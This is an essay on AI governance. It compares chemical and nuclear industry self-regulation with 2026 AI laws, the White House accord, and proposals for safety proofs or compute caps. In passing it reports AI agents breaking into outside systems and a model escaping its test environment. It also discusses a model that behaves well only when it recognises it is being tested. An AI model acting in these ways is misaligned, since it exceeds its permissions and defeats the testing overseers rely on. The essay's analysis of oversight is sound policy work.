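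The main method also produced two estimates that can't both be right. It implies that membership prevented 5.75 accidents of the kinds most relevant to the programme per 100 plants, but only 2.99 in a broader category that includes them. The programme probably did reduce accidents, but the 69% figure is unreliable.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a sensible explanation for the different results. An accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can often prevent one cheaply by paying more attention to safety. Workers also want to avoid getting hurt. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and the law did not limit several of the pollutants, so a company gained little by cutting them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation works best as an addition to government regulation.

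Similarly, AI companies have a stronger business reason to do some kinds of safety work than others. Stopping a model from breaking into a customer's systems protects sales, so a company has good reason to do it even if nobody is checking. Research on controlling a future superintelligence is expensive and brings in little money now, so a company has less reason to do it on its own, as with cutting unregulated pollution.

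Requiring companies that assess themselves to hire an outside auditor may not make them safer. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

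### Inspectors who can call the regulator

The nuclear industry built a tougher system after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The inspectors, who include staff from other operators, spend roughly two weeks watching people work, interviewing them and checking equipment and records. They compare the plant with the industry's best practice, which is often stricter than the law, and give it a grade from 1 to 5.

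The grades are not public, but they are seen by people who can punish a plant for a bad one. Chief executives learn one another's results at a private annual meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer charges lower premiums to plants with good grades. As a last resort, INPO can take its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses the plants. Every operator knows this, so INPO seldom needs to do it. By 2000 it had done so twice, according to King and Lenox. The commission then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

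The operators also share the cost of a major accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every other reactor have to contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care how well the others run their plants.

American reactors became much more reliable over the next two decades, going from about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 to 88% in 2000. Output isn't a direct measure of safety, but a plant that seldom shuts down unexpectedly is usually well run.

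INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for the improvement. The commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners more reason to keep their plants running. All the operators joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers have no group of non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying chemical companies instead. The nuclear case is good evidence that inspectors and a regulator can work well together, but it doesn't show how well the inspectors would have done alone.

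### How AI compares

These cases suggest that self-regulation works better when people can count failures, companies share the consequences, inspectors can see what is happening, and a regulator can act on what the inspectors find.

| | Chemical plants, 1988–2001 | Nuclear plants | AI companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable failures | Serious accidents and reported emissions | Accidents and unplanned shutdowns | Incidents that companies detect and disclose |
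| Shared cost | Reputation | Reputation and accident claims | Mostly reputation |
| Inspectors with access | Not required by the programme | Regular visits to every plant | At some companies, by invitation |
| Regulator behind them | Stronger on accidents than on many emissions | Can shut a plant | Can fine companies, mainly over their own plans in the US |

OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta has also disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its test environment. Such failures can now be counted, but a company finds more of them if it looks harder. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and detects 80% of them, while another has 30 and detects 20%. The first would report eight and the second six, so the more dangerous company would look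 safer. To compare companies by their incident counts, regulators would have to set rules for how companies search as well as what they report.

Even good accident counts may not show whether a rule works. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had data on 304 accidents over almost 24,000 plant-years, and could only just detect an effect. There are perhaps a dozen frontier AI companies, and their models change every few months. An AI regulator would probably have to judge rules by whether staff found and repaired planted faults, because it would take much longer to gather enough data to judge them by accident rates.

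AI companies share a reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed others, and that this spillover grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up Responsible Care, its self-regulatory programme. But if the public stops blaming careful companies for a careless company's accident, the careful ones have less reason to make the careless one improve. Pollution results suggest that Responsible Care may have protected its members' reputations better than it protected people living near their plants.

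Companies that share a reputation may also be tempted to let others do the work of protecting it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem as free riding. Shared financial liability would be harder to ignore, and governments could create it by requiring AI companies to insure one another, as nuclear operators do. OpenAI would then have to help pay for a disaster caused by xAI's model, so the companies would have a strong reason to demand inspections of each other. The scheme would help less with a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

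Two other differences make this approach harder to apply to AI. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they could share their methods without losing customers to each other, whereas AI companies guard their methods closely. INPO's inspectors also knew roughly what a well-run plant looked like, while researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is trying to deceive them. An inspector could check today whether a company's monitoring is switched on and its networks are secure, but would find it much harder to certify that a more capable model has the right aims.

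### What the law requires now

Governments in California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

| | Publish a plan? | Follow it? | Meet an outside standard? | Maximum fine | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | In force from 1 January 2027 |
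| EU AI Act and code of practice | Full plan to the regulator, with a public summary where needed | Yes, for companies that signed the code | Yes, but in general terms | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

SB 53's strictest rules cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and may not punish staff who warn about such risks.

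The threshold for computing power could become a loophole. If better methods let a company train an equally capable model with a third of the computing, a model that once needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need only about 0.7 × 10²⁶ and would fall below the threshold.

The larger weakness is that each company writes the plan it has to follow, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Such a law punishes a company for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one, so it gives lawyers a reason to remove precise promises. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The company gave other, plausible reasons, but a promise that the state could enforce had become riskier to maintain.

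An early dispute was about this sort of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High for hacking, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Only California's attorney general can sue a company under the law, and an outside complaint doesn't oblige the office to do so.

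New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That is a real safety standard, though courts would have had to decide what it meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it much closer to California's law, and the ban was dropped. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and is creating an office to oversee the companies. The law is not yet in force, so the state can't have punished anyone under it.

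The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", regardless of their own policies. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company that signs it must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. It must usually bring in independent evaluators and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act.

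The companies still choose how much risk to accept, so the European standard is looser than the rules for a nuclear plant. But the European Commission can reject a company's reasoning, ask for more information and order it to reduce a risk. Neither American law gives a state these powers. The Commission has had them only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use them.

The size of the fines matters too. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which would barely affect a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, since it takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. American penalties may still work by embarrassing companies and prompting shareholder lawsuits, particularly now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public.

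These laws have already changed companies' written frameworks. OpenAI issued a separate one to comply with them, and it covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, two risks on the EU code's list. There is less evidence that the laws have changed companies' behavior. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI was not monitoring all its tests. The law makes a company follow its own plan, so it can't help much with a danger the plan leaves out.

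### A promise at the White House

The Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Vice President JD Vance stressed in September, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump went further the same day, promising to "never stifle" the growth of AI, which he expects to matter more than the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

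Hours later, on 29 September, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Under the accord, each should have four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
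- an independent outside auditor that checks them again
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal

The board committee may be the most useful addition, because a company can easily ignore warnings from its own staff. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If safety staff could report directly to board members, executives would find it harder to ignore them. This would help only if the directors understood the warnings and were willing to overrule the executives.

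The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed deadlines with the companies. The task force had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Each company has until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls.

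The commitment on board committees is weaker. The companies "will aim" to hold those meetings by the same date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and learn nothing about its models for months.

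The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Critics told Rugaber and colleagues that self-policing was not enough. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued for legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between companies. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Both views may be partly right, because the accord leaves companies free to find better methods but gives a careless company no reason to adopt expensive ones.

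According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. The threat of legislation could give the promises some force, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives force to INPO, but Trump's vow never to stifle AI makes that threat much weaker. When a company decides how much to spend on its new controls, it will probably give more weight to what he would do if it failed than to what the accord recommends. The chemical companies' association wouldn't expel them, and when their programme later required outside certification, the best available study found no clear benefit.

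In June 2026 the federal government ordered the suspension of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. This shows that the government can stop a particular model, despite the president's language about growth. But an order about one model doesn't set a standard for other companies, so it helps them prepare less than a general rule would.

An executive order that month also led to a voluntary testing scheme. Companies can submit an advanced model for government tests up to 30 days before release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). Government testers may have classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that private auditors lack. But a company that expected a bad result could choose not to submit its model, and tests just before release come too late to prevent harm during training or internal use.

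### Amodei's five principles

Amodei called the accord only "a start" when he signed it. In November he proposed five elements for a federal law:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
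- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would check whether a company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could make the wait much longer.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government would slow the development of the most capable models when safety had not kept up.

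The proposal would give AI much of the oversight that nuclear power has and AI lacks. It would put inspectors in every frontier company, including those that would never invite them, and back them with a regulator. It also covers training and internal use, where the worst incidents of 2026 began.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI is running a pilot. Evaluators who work inside a company every day can notice problems the company would not report, such as staff routinely switching off a monitoring system to save time. But they could lose their independence by working so closely with the people they are judging. INPO reduces this problem by sending a different team every couple of years.

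Evaluators' freedom to act on bad news matters at least as much as their access to information. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review and redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November review. If embedded evaluators needed the company's permission to speak, they would be closer to consultants than inspectors. A law could give them the right to take urgent concerns straight to a regulator, as INPO can.

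Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum, so that states could still pass stricter rules in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the new law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and thinks liability is essential but isn't enough on its own. That seems right, because lawsuits work well for damage a company can pay for but are no use after a catastrophe that destroys the company or the courts.

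Anthropic would benefit from some of these rules, because it already does part of what they require and a smaller competitor might struggle to afford the assessments and audits. This is a reason to examine the details, especially which companies the law would cover, but a rule can help the company that proposes it and still make everyone safer. Lifland, who has no commercial interest in Anthropic's success, supports the first three principles. Lifland also likes the waiting period but wants it to be longer, because the AI Futures Project's model suggests that 60 to 90 days would delay the most dangerous systems by only a few months.

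### Proof of safety or a cap on computing?

The sharpest disagreement is about how a government should slow AI down. Amodei favours blocking the training or use of models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland and the AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power companies use for research to make AI more capable. OpenAI's proposed limits, which also depend on proof of adequate safeguards, are closer to Amodei's approach.

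A rule that requires proof of safety addresses the risk directly. Companies could continue development only if they had found a reliable way to control their models, so they would have a strong reason to invest in safety research. A cap on computing would slow the most careful company as much as the most careless, and a model trained under the cap could still be dangerous.

But nobody knows how to supply the proof. METR repeatedly found flaws in Anthropic's arguments about models that were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. A regulator would have to judge harder arguments about stronger models, while a company's best researchers and lawyers pressed it to approve them. Lifland expects bitter disputes over such decisions because the science of measuring risk is immature. He still wants the government to have the power to block a model, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge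 themselves.

The proof a regulator asks for could be hard to provide. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that a model attempts sabotage in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. The company would need about 3,000 test runs without a single attempt, because a model that attempted sabotage once in every 1,000 runs on average would still have a 5% chance of passing them all. A company can manage that many runs, but if the model recognises tests and behaves well only during them, even 3 million clean runs wouldn't justify that confidence.

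Inspectors can check a cap on computing without having to determine whether a model has secret aims. If a company has 100,000 research chips and the law lets it use up to 15% of them for capability research, auditors have to find out what the chips are being used for. The cap would also begin to slow progress immediately.

Companies could still cheat by labelling capability research as safety work. The line between them is blurry, since teaching a model to make fewer mistakes might count as safety research but also makes the model more capable. If the company in the example disguised another 5,000 chips' worth of capability research this way, it would exceed the legal limit by a third. Auditors would need to read the researchers' code and plans as well as count chips, and many cases would be borderline. These disputes would be easier to settle than disputes about whether a superhuman system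 is trustworthy, because auditors could see what the researchers were trying to do.

A cap also has no natural end, so after a year somebody has to decide whether to lift it. That decision should be based on evidence that companies can control the next generation of models. A government that adopted a cap would therefore still need to develop the tests that Amodei's approach depends on, but it would have more time and wouldn't have to treat the tests as ready before they were.

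For 2027, the cap is the better main rule because inspectors could enforce it with methods that exist or nearly exist. The government should also be able to block a model that fails a clear test, for example by breaking out of its test environment. Neither rule is likely to become federal law while Trump opposes restrictions, and a cap in the United States alone would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump later made clear that he wanted to do little more because he considered America ahead.
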